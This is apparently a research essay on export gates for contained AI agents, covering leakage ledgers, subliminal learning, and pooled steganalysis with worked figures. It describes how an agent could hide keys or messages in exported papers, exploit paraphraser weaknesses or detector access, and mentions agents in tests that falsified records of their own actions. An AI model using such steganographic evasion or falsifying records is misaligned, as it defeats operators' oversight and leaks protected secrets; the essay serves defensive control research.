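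The limit is useful for an export gate because it holds whether or not the protocol works. Ten yes-or-no answers carry at most ten bits, even if the agent lies in all of them. The number of answers has to stay fixed, though. If the agent could end the exchange early, there would be 2,047 possible sequences of answers, or about 11 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues warn that someone with access to a model could use the same method to extract more proprietary information per bit. A rival that has nearly worked out a secret training method may need only a few yes-or-no answers to correct its remaining mistakes. The gate would still count the bits correctly, but the count would understate how useful those bits were to the rival.

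### Traits that pass through datasets

Training on a dataset can also change a model in ways that nobody would notice by reading the data. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then had it do something unrelated, such as continue a sequence of random numbers. They filtered out any reference to the animal and trained a "student" copy of the model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before.

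Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per teacher. The effect appeared in the open models Qwen and Gemma but was almost absent in Ministral. In one of the largest changes, Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary numbers and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher told to favour him. Some traits shifted in the opposite direction. For example, students of elephant-loving teachers became less likely to name elephants.

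Two of their findings matter for sanitization. The effect became stronger when they restricted the sequences to single digits, although they had expected it to weaken because the teacher had less room to encode anything. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A gate using a similar check would have found almost nothing.

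Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small adapter instead of all its weights. They found that transfer peaked at intermediate adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student seeing similar instructions in training and testing. In one case, a student gave wolves as its answer 50.4% of the time under its training instructions, but 12.9% of the time without them. The rate before training was 8.9%.

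Other positive results do not clearly contradict this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight of its new training tasks, but it also used LoRA. It proposes a method for detecting and blocking the transfer that did not harm task performance in its experiments. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

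Gisler and colleagues tested a setup closer to the rewriting model at the gate. Their teacher models paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and a second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1. Preference for two other animals rose slightly, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. When a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about them, its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found similar transfer of a preference for tigers through paraphrases in a Llama model.

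The paraphraser in these experiments was the model with the trait, so the results show that a rewriter can add a trait to a dataset. That is a reason not to use a copy of the agent to rewrite the agent's drafts. The experiments do not establish that a trait in a draft would survive rewriting by a neutral model.

Even a table of scores may carry a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model learned from the scores that a judge model gave its answers, and in some settings it picked up the judge's preference. Transfer stopped when the experimenters removed the difference in scores between judges. The results were uneven across 48 combinations of student, trait and method, and in many of them the experiments did not establish transfer.

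These experiments reveal little about capacity. Identifying one of ten animals takes 3.3 bits, while an agent using a deliberate code could put about a million bits into 10,000 sequences of ten numbers between 0 and 999. The experiments matter because they show that the sender and the reader need no agreed code. Someone outside only has to train a suitable model on the data, and may not know that there is anything to receive. Evidence for transfer between different models is mixed, so the risk is clearest when the outsider trains a copy of the model that produced the dataset.

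### Why tests give only a lower bound

To measure what survives sanitization, a tester uses a code to hide messages in artifacts, runs the artifacts through the sanitizer and tries to read the messages back. This gives the rate for that code. Capacity is the highest rate any code can achieve, so it is at least as high as the best measured rate and may be much higher.

Roger and Greenblatt treat their estimate as an upper bound only on the assumption that models cannot devise better schemes than theirs. They also left out schemes that exploit weaknesses in a particular paraphraser, reasoning that a developer could retrain the paraphraser after such a scheme appeared. An agent that works behind one gate for months might find those weaknesses by comparing its drafts with the published versions.

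Testers can also miss leakage because of how they score messages. Roger and Greenblatt count how often a whole message arrives intact and assume that every other attempt conveys nothing. They acknowledge that this underestimates capacity, though other approximations gave similar results in their tests. The problem is greater when many exports carry the same secret. Suppose a decoder recovers each bit of a 32-bit watermark with 55% accuracy, only slightly better than chance. Each document still carries about 0.23 bits of information, so with suitable error correction a 256-bit key could leak in roughly 1,100 documents.

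Results also depend on who does the decoding. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) measures hidden content by how much more a message improves the decisions of a receiver who knows the code than those of a similar agent who does not. This can reveal a code that leaves no statistical trace in the text, because the receiver eventually has to act on the hidden information. But the tester needs access to a capable receiver and has to choose a task in which the hidden information is useful. For example, a test based on mathematics problems would miss a message about a cryptographic key, because the message would not improve the receiver's answers.

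An upper bound has to come from the design of the gate. In one design that combines rewriting with a schema, the agent fills in an outline with 40 fields and 16 options for each, and a trusted model writes the paper from the outline alone. The paper can then carry at most 160 bits of the agent's choices, including through codes that nobody has thought of. The trusted model must not see the original draft, and the paper can contain only what the outline can express.

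## How a leakage ledger would run at the export gate

When a paper must be written from the 40-field outline, the operators know before writing begins that it can leak at most 160 bits. A leakage ledger is a running record that subtracts figures like this from a fixed total, the leakage budget. The ledger is a kind of privacy filter, because the gate simplifies or refuses the next export when the remaining budget is too small for it.

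### The procedure

The operators first decide which payloads to protect and how much of each they can let leak. Suppose the facility holds a 256-bit key and they want at least 128 bits of uncertainty to remain. The budget is 128 bits, and even if all of it leaks, someone who can test a trillion guesses succeeds with a probability of at most one in 3 × 10²⁶. If an outsider should have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code, the budget for that code is just under 10 bits. A message has no fixed size, so the operators decide how long a leaked message they could tolerate. At eight bits per character, 128 bits is enough for 16 characters.

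They then publish a calendar of release slots and assign each slot a format, such as an outline or the ten-bit experiment report described earlier. The format determines the charge before the agent submits anything. From then on, the gate repeats one loop:

```
spent = 0
for each release slot on the public calendar:
    format = the format planned for this slot
    while spent + charge(format) > budget:
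        format = the next simpler format   # if none is left, stop exports
    spent = spent + charge(format)
    append (slot, format, charge, spent) to the ledger
    if the agent's draft passes review:
        release the draft, sanitized to fit the format
    else:
        leave the slot empty

charge(format) = log2(number of forms the format allows + 1)
```

The extra 1 in the charge is for an empty slot, which the agent can cause on purpose. The gate writes the ledger entry before it releases the artifact. If the system crashes between the two steps, the ledger shows too much leakage instead of too little.

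With a budget of 128 bits, the ledger might look like this:

| Slot | What the gate does | Charge (bits) | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases a paper written from a 20-field outline | 80.000 | 80.000 |
| 2 | Releases an experiment report | 10.001 | 90.001 |
| 3 | Refuses a report and leaves the slot empty | 10.001 | 100.003 |
| 4 | Releases an experiment report | 10.001 | 110.004 |
| 5 | Releases an experiment report | 10.001 | 120.006 |
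| 6 | Cuts a report to two fields and releases it | 5.044 | 125.050 |
| 7 | Cuts a report to one yes-or-no answer and releases it | 1.585 | 126.635 |

In slot 8, even a yes-or-no answer would exceed the budget, so exports stop. The public record determines every simplification and the final stop, so they carry no further information.

If the agent can choose between formats, the ledger must also count that choice, because it can carry information. Counting only 10 bits for a report and 80 for an outline would understate the leakage by up to one bit per slot. The ledger remains valid if the gate assigns each possible outcome y a bit count c(y) such that the values of 2^(−c(y)) add up to at most 1, because at most 2^T different transcripts can then stay within T bits. With two formats, adding one bit to each count is enough.

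### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that could edit the ledger could give itself a new budget. Agents in the July 2026 tests falsified some records of their own actions, so the ledger cannot be an ordinary file inside the facility. In Airlock, the design with two virtual machines, Abdollahi and colleagues keep the policy and the audit log in the mediator's machine, so an agent that takes complete control of its own machine still cannot change them. The design also anchors the log in an external append-only record, so an auditor can detect changes to earlier entries even if an attacker later takes over the mediator.

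They warn that the hardware protections do not by themselves stop someone from replacing stored data with an older copy. For a leakage ledger, that would be as damaging as forgery, because restoring last month's copy would remove all the leakage recorded since then from the total. The gate could guard against this by comparing its total with the external record before each release. Outsiders may then be able to see the entries, which is harmless if the recorded amounts follow a public calendar but not if the entries describe refused drafts.

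### One ledger or several

A single ledger for the whole facility is the simplest option, and it is the only one that limits messages, since an agent can compose a message without access to any secret. But a single budget has to be small enough to protect the smallest secret. A one-gigabyte limit on exports might be acceptable for a terabyte of model weights, but it gives a 256-bit key no protection.

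A separate ledger for each small secret helps if only some projects can reach that secret. Suppose one project uses a signing key and nine others have never had access to it. Artifacts from those nine don't count toward the key's ledger, provided that the key has not influenced their work through shared files or other agents. The operators therefore have to track indirect access as well as direct access. If the projects aren't separated in this way, every artifact counts toward every ledger, and keeping separate ledgers doesn't help.

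If a project can reach two keys, the gate must charge each of its artifacts in full to both keys' ledgers. An agent could use all the capacity of a 10-bit artifact to leak either key, and the gate cannot detect which. Charging five bits to each ledger would let the agent leak twice the permitted amount from one key.

The same secret may also appear in more than one place. Yuan and colleagues, whose system protects a user's private documents, recommend keeping a ledger for each document. But if an account code appears in both a bank statement and a letter, two ledgers with budgets of 4 nats each would permit 8 nats of leakage about the code. For an export gate, keeping a ledger for each secret is safer than keeping one for each file.

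### Pooling across agents and copies

All agents that can reach a secret have to share its ledger. Ten copies with separate 20-bit budgets could send a total of 200 bits, because the outside reader can combine what they publish. A newer model that replaces the agent and can read its files has to use the same ledger, as does a second facility that holds the same key.

Artifacts that arrive at the same time can overdraw a shared balance. If 5 bits remain and two gate processes each approve a 4-bit artifact after reading that balance, the total goes over budget by 3 bits. The gate therefore has to handle charges one at a time, even if reviewers work in parallel. The operators could also divide the budget among projects in advance, so that one busy project can't use it all. The shares must add up to no more than the total, and any transfer between them has to follow a public rule or count as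 a further signal.

A new instance of the agent has to inherit its predecessor's leakage balance. If every weekly reset restored an allowance of 10 bits, the facility could leak 260 bits in 26 weeks, more than the length of a 256-bit key, without exceeding the limit in any week's ledger.

### Apple's daily allowances

Apple ran a system with renewable allowances on its customers' computers and phones. In 2016, it began using differential privacy to collect statistics on such things as emoji and newly typed words. The device adds noise to each record before sending it, so Apple never receives the original. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, took the software apart to find out how much privacy loss it allowed. They found a stored balance for each type of data, which fell by one with every record sent and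 rose again each day:

| Data type | Loss per record (ε) | Records added to the balance each day | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Tang and colleagues found no lifetime cap, so the permitted loss grew by 16 for each day since the user opted in, reaching 2,880 after 180 days. The links feature did not seem to work on Macs yet, so the actual maximum there was 6 per day. On iOS 10.1.1 it was 14 per day.

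Unused allowance rolled over. In one example, someone types no emoji for 20 days and then types 20 in ten languages, and the device sends ten records that day and ten the next. Rollover would be harmless under a fixed lifetime total, because it affects only the timing of the loss. The total loss grew without limit because the allowance was renewed.

The stored balance was also poorly protected. Apple had made the configuration files hard to change, but anyone with administrator rights could edit the balance itself and so permit more loss. Twice in six months, the researchers saw a balance jump and could not explain why. Apple could raise the allowances too. The daily number of new-word records doubled between two versions of macOS, and a test version of iOS 11 added at least 29 to the daily loss.

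Wired reported in September 2017 that Apple disputed many of the findings, including how far it could link data to a particular user, and said that collection was opt-in. Apple argued that the researchers had added together the privacy losses for different types of data as if someone could correlate them. It said that it did not correlate them, did not build profiles of individuals over time, and discarded identifiers such as IP addresses.

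Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, replied that differential privacy is supposed to protect users even if the company collecting the data behaves badly. Apple could change its other safeguards without users knowing, and someone else might find a way to correlate the data. Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, gave Wired the example of a user with a one-in-a-million medical condition whose phone reports on it daily with ε = 14. After one report, an analyst could be about 50% certain that the user had the condition, and after two, almost 100%. These figures match the definition's worst case, in which each report multiplies the odds by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

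For comparison, Wired reported that Google's figures for its own system in Chrome were an ε of 2 for any one piece of data and a limit of 8 or 9 over a user's lifetime.

Later that year, Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* described a guarantee that applied to single events, such as typing one emoji, and a daily limit on the number of records of each type. A 2022 copy of Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* acknowledges that many observations of a single user could in theory reveal information about that person's activity. It lists daily limits but no lifetime total. The digital-rights group Access Now credited Apple with not linking reports to users, but said privacy loss, as measured by ε, remained "unbounded in the long run".

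Apple's defence has some merit, because reports that nobody can link are much less useful for studying one person. An export gate can't use that defence, because the facility's artifacts carry its name and an outside reader can link them all. The artifacts may also all concern the same unchanging secret, whereas Apple's guarantee covered a different emoji each time. A contained facility therefore needs a lifetime total, and the ledger should record any increase as a change to that total.

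### Refusals and feedback

The sample ledger counts an empty slot as one possible outcome. If the gate also publishes a reason for each refusal, every reason is a separate outcome, because the agent can design a draft to fail for a particular reason. With eight possible reasons, a yes-or-no slot has ten outcomes instead of three, and the charge rises from 1.6 bits to 3.3.

If the gate measures leakage by counting the forms an artifact is permitted to take, the ledger does not need to add leakage for private feedback to the agent. A reviewer's comments may help the agent choose among those forms, but they do not create new ones. Feedback is more dangerous where a limit depends on the reviewers' judgement, since the agent can learn what they overlook. If the ledger records less leakage because of noise, it must also count discarded attempts.

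Reviewers who read refused drafts can also carry information out of the facility when they go home, and the public ledger would not show it. The same problem arose in the audit in which a secret code reached a cloud server only in rejected drafts. Operators could have a program do the first review, or keep a second ledger of what each reviewer has seen.

The agent could learn from outside comments on a published paper which pieces of a payload had arrived, or which code the reader expected. This feedback would remove much of the difficulty of coordinating without communication, but it would not increase the number of forms the gate permits, so the ledger's limit would still hold.

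### When the budget runs out

The ledger is useful only if exports stop or change when the budget runs out. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) build this limit into a language model that generates text from private data. Before each token, their program checks whether the next charge would push the total over the budget. If so, it returns a public fallback instead. This switch, like the stop in the sample ledger, depends only on the record of earlier charges.

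A facility could continue to publish work that does not depend on the agent's choices, such as summaries of the facility's earlier public papers written by a model that has never been inside it. The operators can also replace a cryptographic key and start a new ledger for the new key. Replacement does not work for model weights and training methods, because a stolen copy remains useful.

Operators will also face pressure to raise the budget, especially if the agent has just drafted something valuable. Each additional 10 bits multiplies the outsider's best chance of guessing a key by up to 1,024. Going from 128 bits to 168 would leave a 256-bit key with at least 88 bits of uncertainty, which may still be acceptable, but six such increases would leave no guaranteed uncertainty. A decision prompted by an unpublished draft is also a visible response to something the agent did, so operators have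 to count it in the ledger. They can avoid making this decision under pressure by reserving part of the original budget for urgent releases, such as security fixes.

### A working ledger for private documents

Yuan and colleagues built and tested a ledger for their planted-code audit, a simpler setting where only the small model on the user's device reads the private document. The larger cloud model sees a public view that the user has approved, such as the question alone. The two models write an answer together, and the ledger limits how much the answer reveals to the cloud.

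In the ADLER protocol, the cloud proposes the next few tokens and sends its probabilities for the 64 likeliest options at each position. The device chooses every token itself. When its choice differs from the cloud's, or when it has used up a block of eight tokens, it sends the cloud the answer so far and asks it to continue. Rejected options never leave the device, so everything the cloud receives is determined by the public view and the answer. This part of the guarantee holds even if the cloud is malicious.

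The device starts from a public reference p, made from the cloud's probabilities, and shifts it towards tokens that the private document supports. The new probabilities μ are proportional to

p(x) e^(λs(x)),

where s(x) is a score. In the arithmetic tests described below, it is based on how much likelier the small model finds token x after reading the document. The weight λ runs from 0, which leaves the reference unchanged, to 1. The charge for the token is

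Σ μ(x) ln(μ(x)/p(x)),

the average amount by which the shifted probabilities favour the chosen token. At each position, the device uses the largest λ that the remaining budget can pay for, then subtracts the charge. When nothing is left, it samples from the public reference for the rest of the answer.

Suppose the answer is a six-digit code, each digit is one token, and the reference considers all ten digits equally likely. Making the first digit certain uses ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Making all six certain uses 13.8 nats, exactly the information in the code. With a budget of 4 nats, the device could give the first digit with certainty and the second with a probability of about 89%. The remaining four would be guesses.

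Because the charges along every possible answer stay within the budget β, the chain rule limits the cloud's mutual information with the private documents to β nats. Yuan and colleagues also show that the total variation distance between any two documents with the same public view is at most √(2β). This bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, at any budget above half a nat, so it is uninformative at the budgets they tested. The guarantee does not cover timing, which can depend on how long the device spends processing the document. The budget applies to a single answer, so a user who asks n questions about one document could disclose up to nβ nats.

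They ran the same audit on ADLER, planting codes in 96 documents and asking for the code in half of them. None of the ADLER configurations sent the full code to the cloud outside the answer. With 48 sessions of each type, this result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 6.1%. As a stronger check, they reconstructed all 57,372 recorded transcripts from the public view, the answer and the cloud's replies alone.

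The answers contained the code in 46 of 48 cases when the budget was unlimited and in none when it was 4 or 16 nats. Only the 4-nat budget gave a useful guarantee, which limited the chance of guessing the code to 0.34. A budget of 16 nats is more than the information in the code, so the theorem does not guarantee that the code will stay out of the answers, although it did in this experiment.

The cost was clearest in tests on school arithmetic problems. The cloud saw each problem with its numbers masked, while a small model with half a billion parameters saw the numbers but reasoned poorly. One run at different budgets gave these results:

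| Budget per answer (nats) | Average charge (nats) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cloud alone) | 0 | about 1% |
| 16 | 16 | 1% |
| 32 | 32 | 6% |
| 64 | 59 | 49% |
| Unlimited | 71 | 75% |

With step-by-step solutions, a 16-nat budget gave almost none of the gain and a 64-nat budget gave about two-thirds of it. These solutions repeat the private numbers many times, so a small budget runs out before the answer is complete. Questions about documents have short answers and used far fewer nats. The median was 10 nats, and on one set of questions a 16-nat budget kept the whole improvement.

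An alternative without a ledger did nearly as well on the arithmetic. The cloud wrote a program for the masked problem, and the device ran it offline on the real numbers. This solved 69% of the problems and disclosed nothing beyond the public view. The ledger method solved 8 to 10 percentage points more, depending on the small model, but used an average of 52 to 72 nats of its leakage allowance per answer. This is a reason to look for a way to do the work without an allowance before deciding how large an allowance to give at an export gate.

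The user can allow even less leakage when a short secret needs strong protection: only 0.006 nats to hold the chance of guessing a six-digit code to 0.001. The figure is this small because the ledger limits average leakage. A process that gives the true code one time in 1,000 and a random wrong code otherwise leaks only 0.006 nats on average, yet it reaches the 0.001 limit on guessing. A ledger that counts permitted forms limits the leakage in every outcome, so it can allow almost 10 bits, or 6.9 nats, for the same protection.

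ADLER guards a client's documents and relies on the client, who wants to keep the secret. The client's device has both sets of probabilities and adds the randomness honestly. At an export gate, the agent writes the artifact and may be trying to leak information. The gate cannot see the probabilities behind the agent's choices, and the agent could report false ones to reduce its charge. The gate would therefore have to charge each released token by how unlikely it was under the public reference. The compression results showed that this comes to more than a thousand bits for a page or two of ordinary text. The experiments show that a ledger can run token by token and enforce its limit, but they do not show that useful research would fit within that limit.

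### How much of the charge actually leaks

A ledger counts what could leak, so its total may be far above what actually leaks. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani could measure the difference because they made the secret small enough to calculate with. They created 128 overlapping subsets of a private collection of articles, with every article in exactly 64 of them, and trained a separate adapter for the language model GPT-2 on each subset. The secret was which subset was the real one, which is 7 bits of information.

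For each token, the original public model picks 200 candidates and all 128 adapted models vote among them. A trusted program adds noise to the real model's vote and releases the winning token. It adds more noise the more the models disagree, and none if they all agree, because the token then reveals nothing about which model is real. The program also tracks what an observer could have inferred so far and adjusts the noise accordingly.

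The ledger counts a fixed b nats of leakage per token, so T tokens leak at most bT nats. At the smallest setting, b = 2⁻³², a million tokens leak at most 0.00023 nats. Someone trying to tell whether a particular article was in the real subset would then be right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The system still kept 74% of the improvement from training on the private articles.

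A fixed budget becomes harder to use as the number of exports grows. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared their method with PMixED, which divides a fixed differential-privacy budget among all the tokens it expects to release. When both methods had the same limit on an observer's success, PMixED kept at most 56% of the available improvement, and only 1% to 3% by a million tokens. Their method kept 98% throughout, because tokens on which the models agree need no noise.

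The measured leakage was roughly 17% of the amount charged, based on the change in the observer's uncertainty between the start and end of 4,096-token sessions. At the largest budget measured this way, the ledger charges 0.0625 nats per session, so about 0.011 nats leaked. The gap probably arises because the ledger charges the full amount even when the models agree and nothing leaks. The share of tokens on which the models disagreed fits this explanation, but it came from a separate experiment.

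An export gate could not safely refund the other 83%, because the models in this study were not trying to leak anything and a trusted program controlled the noise. An agent trying to send a payload can choose its artifacts to use every form the gate permits, so the leakage could equal the charge.

The study also shows how much the choice of payload in the first step matters. The researchers forced some of the models to memorise a planted string. At one budget, an observer could not tell whether the real model was one of them, but the system still produced the string, about equally often either way. The ledger had correctly limited what the text revealed about the training data, but it did not protect the string because the researchers had not chosen the string as the payload.

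## What testing many exports together can detect

A leakage ledger counts all the information the agent could have hidden in its exports, whether or not it hid any. Operators can also look for evidence that the agent is hiding information. One artifact rarely provides enough evidence, but a large collection may show a small, consistent departure from what honest work would produce.

The research on this comes from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, and most of its experiments use photographs. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) describes a General Electric employee who emailed himself a single image of a sunset that concealed 40 Excel and MATLAB files.

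### Pooling weak evidence

Ker, in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), considers investigators who seize a computer full of pictures. Even a good detector of hidden messages makes mistakes, so testing each picture separately will flag some on an innocent person's computer. Ker proposes scoring every picture and combining the scores into one verdict on the whole collection. According to *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis* (2025), this is still the usual design.

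At an export gate, the score might measure how unusual a paper's wording is, or how far the last digits in a table differ from the expected pattern. The verdict would not show which artifacts carry the payload or what the payload contains.

How the operators combine scores affects what they can find. An average depends only on the total amount hidden, however the agent divides it among artifacts. Counting the scores above the normal midpoint ignores how far above it they are, so it can miss a large payload in a few artifacts. A likelihood-ratio test measures whether the scores are better explained by every artifact being honest or by some carrying a payload. Ker expects this test to do best on very large collections, but it requires a model of how honest scores vary.

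### The square-root law

Suppose honest scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and vary independently from one artifact to the next. Each hidden bit raises an artifact's score by s on average. If the agent hides b bits in each of n artifacts, the sum of the scores rises by nsb. The random variation in that sum has a standard deviation of only √n, because high and low scores partly cancel. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

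z = nsb/√n = sb√n.

To keep z at a fixed level, the agent has to reduce b in proportion to 1/√n. The total it can hide is then

nb = (z/s)√n.

Take s = 0.01 and z = 2. If the gate raises an alarm when the sum is two standard deviations above the honest average, it catches this agent half the time and accuses an honest one 2.3% of the time. The agent can hide the following amounts at that level of risk:

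| Artifacts | Total hidden (bits) | Share per artifact (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 6,325 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 |

With 100 times as many artifacts, the smallest total leak that a combined test can detect rises tenfold, so the smallest detectable leak per artifact falls tenfold. If the agent hid 20 bits in each of 10,000 artifacts, the sum of their scores would be 20 standard deviations too high. Testing the artifacts one at a time would detect little, because 20 bits move a single score by only 0.2 standard deviations. A test that caught half of those artifacts would also flag 42% of honest ones.

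The noise here is the natural variation in honest work, whereas the square root in advanced composition comes from noise that the gate adds. This law limits only undetected leakage, so it does not stop an agent that is willing to be caught, and an alarm cannot recall artifacts that outsiders already have.

Testing many exports together gives small secrets almost no protection. To send a 256-bit key in 100 artifacts, the agent needs 2.56 bits in each, which gives z = 0.26. A test that detected this leak half the time would also flag an honest agent about 40% of the time.

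Ker proved a formal version in 2007, which Vlasov restates. If the hidden total grows faster than √n, where n is the number of objects, some pooled test becomes almost perfect as n grows. If the total grows more slowly and the hider spreads it evenly, every pooled test ends up little better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the objects are alike and that both sides know how many there are.

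An agent that expects to export indefinitely has to hide less than one that knows the number of exports, n, in advance. With the best weighting of the scores, artifact i adds (sb_i)² to z², where b_i is the number of bits it carries. If b_i falls as 1/√i, z² grows in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which has no limit, so the operators eventually catch the agent. To avoid this, the agent has to reduce b_i faster than 1/√i, and the total number of hidden bits then grows more slowly than √n. In a six-month programme with a published calendar, the agent knows n and can plan how much to hide in each artifact.

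The same law applies in radio when a sender wants to hide that it is transmitting at all. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley published the result for channels with normally distributed noise in 2013. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) states that n uses of the channel can carry a number of bits proportional to √n while the adversary's false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 1 − ε, compared with 1 for pure guessing. *Covert Communication over Two Types of Additive Noise Channels* (2023) gives the covert capacity per use as zero, because √n/n shrinks towards zero as n grows.

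*Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) reports that the radio version normally requires the sender and receiver to share a secret beforehand, although for some channels they don't need one if the receiver's channel is better than the adversary's. The agent has neither advantage, because it cannot arrange a secret with its reader and the operators see every artifact at least as clearly as the reader does. The survey also describes an exception that favours the sender, in which a sender with enough shared key can signal undetected at a steady rate through the timing of items in a queue. This is another reason to release artifacts on fixed dates.

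### What the image experiments found

Ker tested pooled detection on 14,000 photographs, each 640 by 416 pixels, using a method of hiding data that detectors already handled fairly well. Testing images one at a time, the detector could catch half of those filled to capacity while flagging about one in 5,000 clean images, which had no hidden data. Smaller payloads required pooling. The batches ranged from 10 to 4,000 images. Ker drew 10,000 clean batches of each size as a baseline, then 1,000 batches with hidden data for each setting.

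In three of the settings, pooling gave some information but was unreliable:

| Images in the batch | Average share of capacity used | Total hidden (in full images) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

From the first row to the last, the batch grows a hundredfold and the hidden total grows tenfold. The match is approximate because Ker tested only a few settings and "poor reliability" covers a range of error rates. But reliability improved rapidly when the batch grew and the share stayed the same.

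Ker's theory predicts that the undetected total grows somewhat faster for the averaging test on these images. The detector was occasionally very wrong about an innocent picture, and such outliers make an average converge slowly. With the distribution that Ker fitted, the total would grow as n to the power 0.62, or about 17-fold for a hundredfold increase in images. Research artifacts probably have outliers too, such as a paper that consists mostly of tables, so the operators would need a score that no single unusual artifact can dominate.

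Later experiments varied the size of the image instead of the number of images, treating each image as a batch of small regions. Ker and three co-authors measured detectability with four methods in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) and found close agreement with the law. Vlasov repeated part of that work with newer tools, including a detector for compressed images that used 22,510 statistical features instead of the 274 used in 2008. She cropped images from two collections, of 9,539 and 10,000 images, to several sizes and increased the payload with image size at different rates. The law still appeared to hold, although slightly faster growth, at √n log n, also seemed to fit.

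More recent results are less favourable to the defender. *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation* (Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich, 2024) studied a hider who uses a detector to plan. The total amount of data hidden without detection grew as n to the power 0.85 over at least tens of thousands of uses. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in n allows about 50 times as much hidden data, compared with ten times under square-root growth.

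In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) attribute this to images whose detector scores barely change when data is hidden in them. Such images break the assumption that every hidden bit adds to the evidence. The experiments used batches of 16 to 4,096 images and held the defender's average error rate at 20%. When both sides had the same detector, the exponents were mostly around 0.8.

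A defender generally did better with a different detector, even if that detector was not superior. In one pairing, the exponent fell from 0.79 to 0.50. Operators of an export gate should therefore not give the agent access to their detector or to any detailed explanation of its verdicts.

### When the hider can match honest work exactly

The square-root law requires s to be greater than zero. If artifacts with a payload have exactly the same distribution as honest ones, the signal is zero no matter how many scores are pooled. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008) defines security as the altered material having the same probability distribution as the original, so that no statistical test can reliably detect the message. An agent that could hide 10 bits per artifact this way could send 1,000 bits in 100 artifacts and 100,000 bits in 10,000.

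Researchers had good reason to think a perfectly secure system for hiding data in photographs was unlikely. According to the abstract of *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, such a system would have a capacity proportional to the amount of material, but nobody is likely to build one for complex digital media because neither the hider nor the defender knows the source perfectly. A camera's output depends on the scene, the lens and the sensor, and no formula gives the exact probability of a photograph.

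A generative model removes much of that difficulty. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and ordinarily picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings can therefore calculate the distribution of the model's honest text. A hider who has all three knows the source, so the main argument against perfect hiding no longer applies.

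It is less clear that an agent could use this knowledge in its own writing. A model does not normally control the random draws that select its tokens, and it may not have accurate access to its own probabilities. An agent that could run a copy of its weights with its own software would face neither obstacle, which is a reason to keep both the weights and the text-generation software out of its reach.

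The agent also doesn't need perfect imitation if the programme has a limited length. In the worked example, if better imitation reduces s from 0.01 to 0.0001, the undetected total for 100 artifacts rises from 2,000 bits to 200,000. The square-root law still holds, but the capacity left after sanitization may well be the tighter limit. A clean result from a pooled test therefore doesn't justify subtracting leakage already recorded in the ledger, because the most capable hider would pass the test.

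### Research has no stable honest baseline

Pooled testing also requires the operators to know what honest work looks like, and they must know this more accurately as the number of artifacts grows. Ker's detector estimated how much of an image's capacity was in use. On the main collection, its average error for innocent images was 0.00018, which was small enough to ignore. On other kinds of image, such as colour images that had never been compressed, it could be 0.005 or more. An error of that size looks the same as a hider using 0.5% of every image, so large innocent collections set off the alarm. Ker found that training the detector on the right kind of image solved the problem, but the error varied with the source.

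Research output changes far more over time than the pictures in a stock collection do. The agent may work on protein structures in January and compilers in June, using different tools and a different house style. In the worked example, if the average for an honest agent's artifacts drifts by 0.02 standard deviations, a test of 10,000 artifacts gives the same result as if the agent were hiding two bits in each.

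The operators could measure the baseline from a reference set of m artifacts that they know to be honest. The uncertainty in that measurement limits the test, and the smallest average shift that it detects at z = 2 is

2√(1/n + 1/m).

With 100 reference papers and 10,000 exports, this comes to 0.2 standard deviations. The agent could hide 20 bits in each artifact, or about 200,000 bits in total, which is ten times what it could hide if the operators knew the baseline exactly. If the reference set stays the same size, the undetected total eventually grows in proportion to the number of exports, even though the agent's imitation is imperfect.

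A suitable reference set may not exist. Papers by people or by an older model differ from the agent's papers for reasons unrelated to hidden data. The agent's own early exports match its style, but if it has been hiding data since the first day, those exports contain hidden data too, and the test finds no change.

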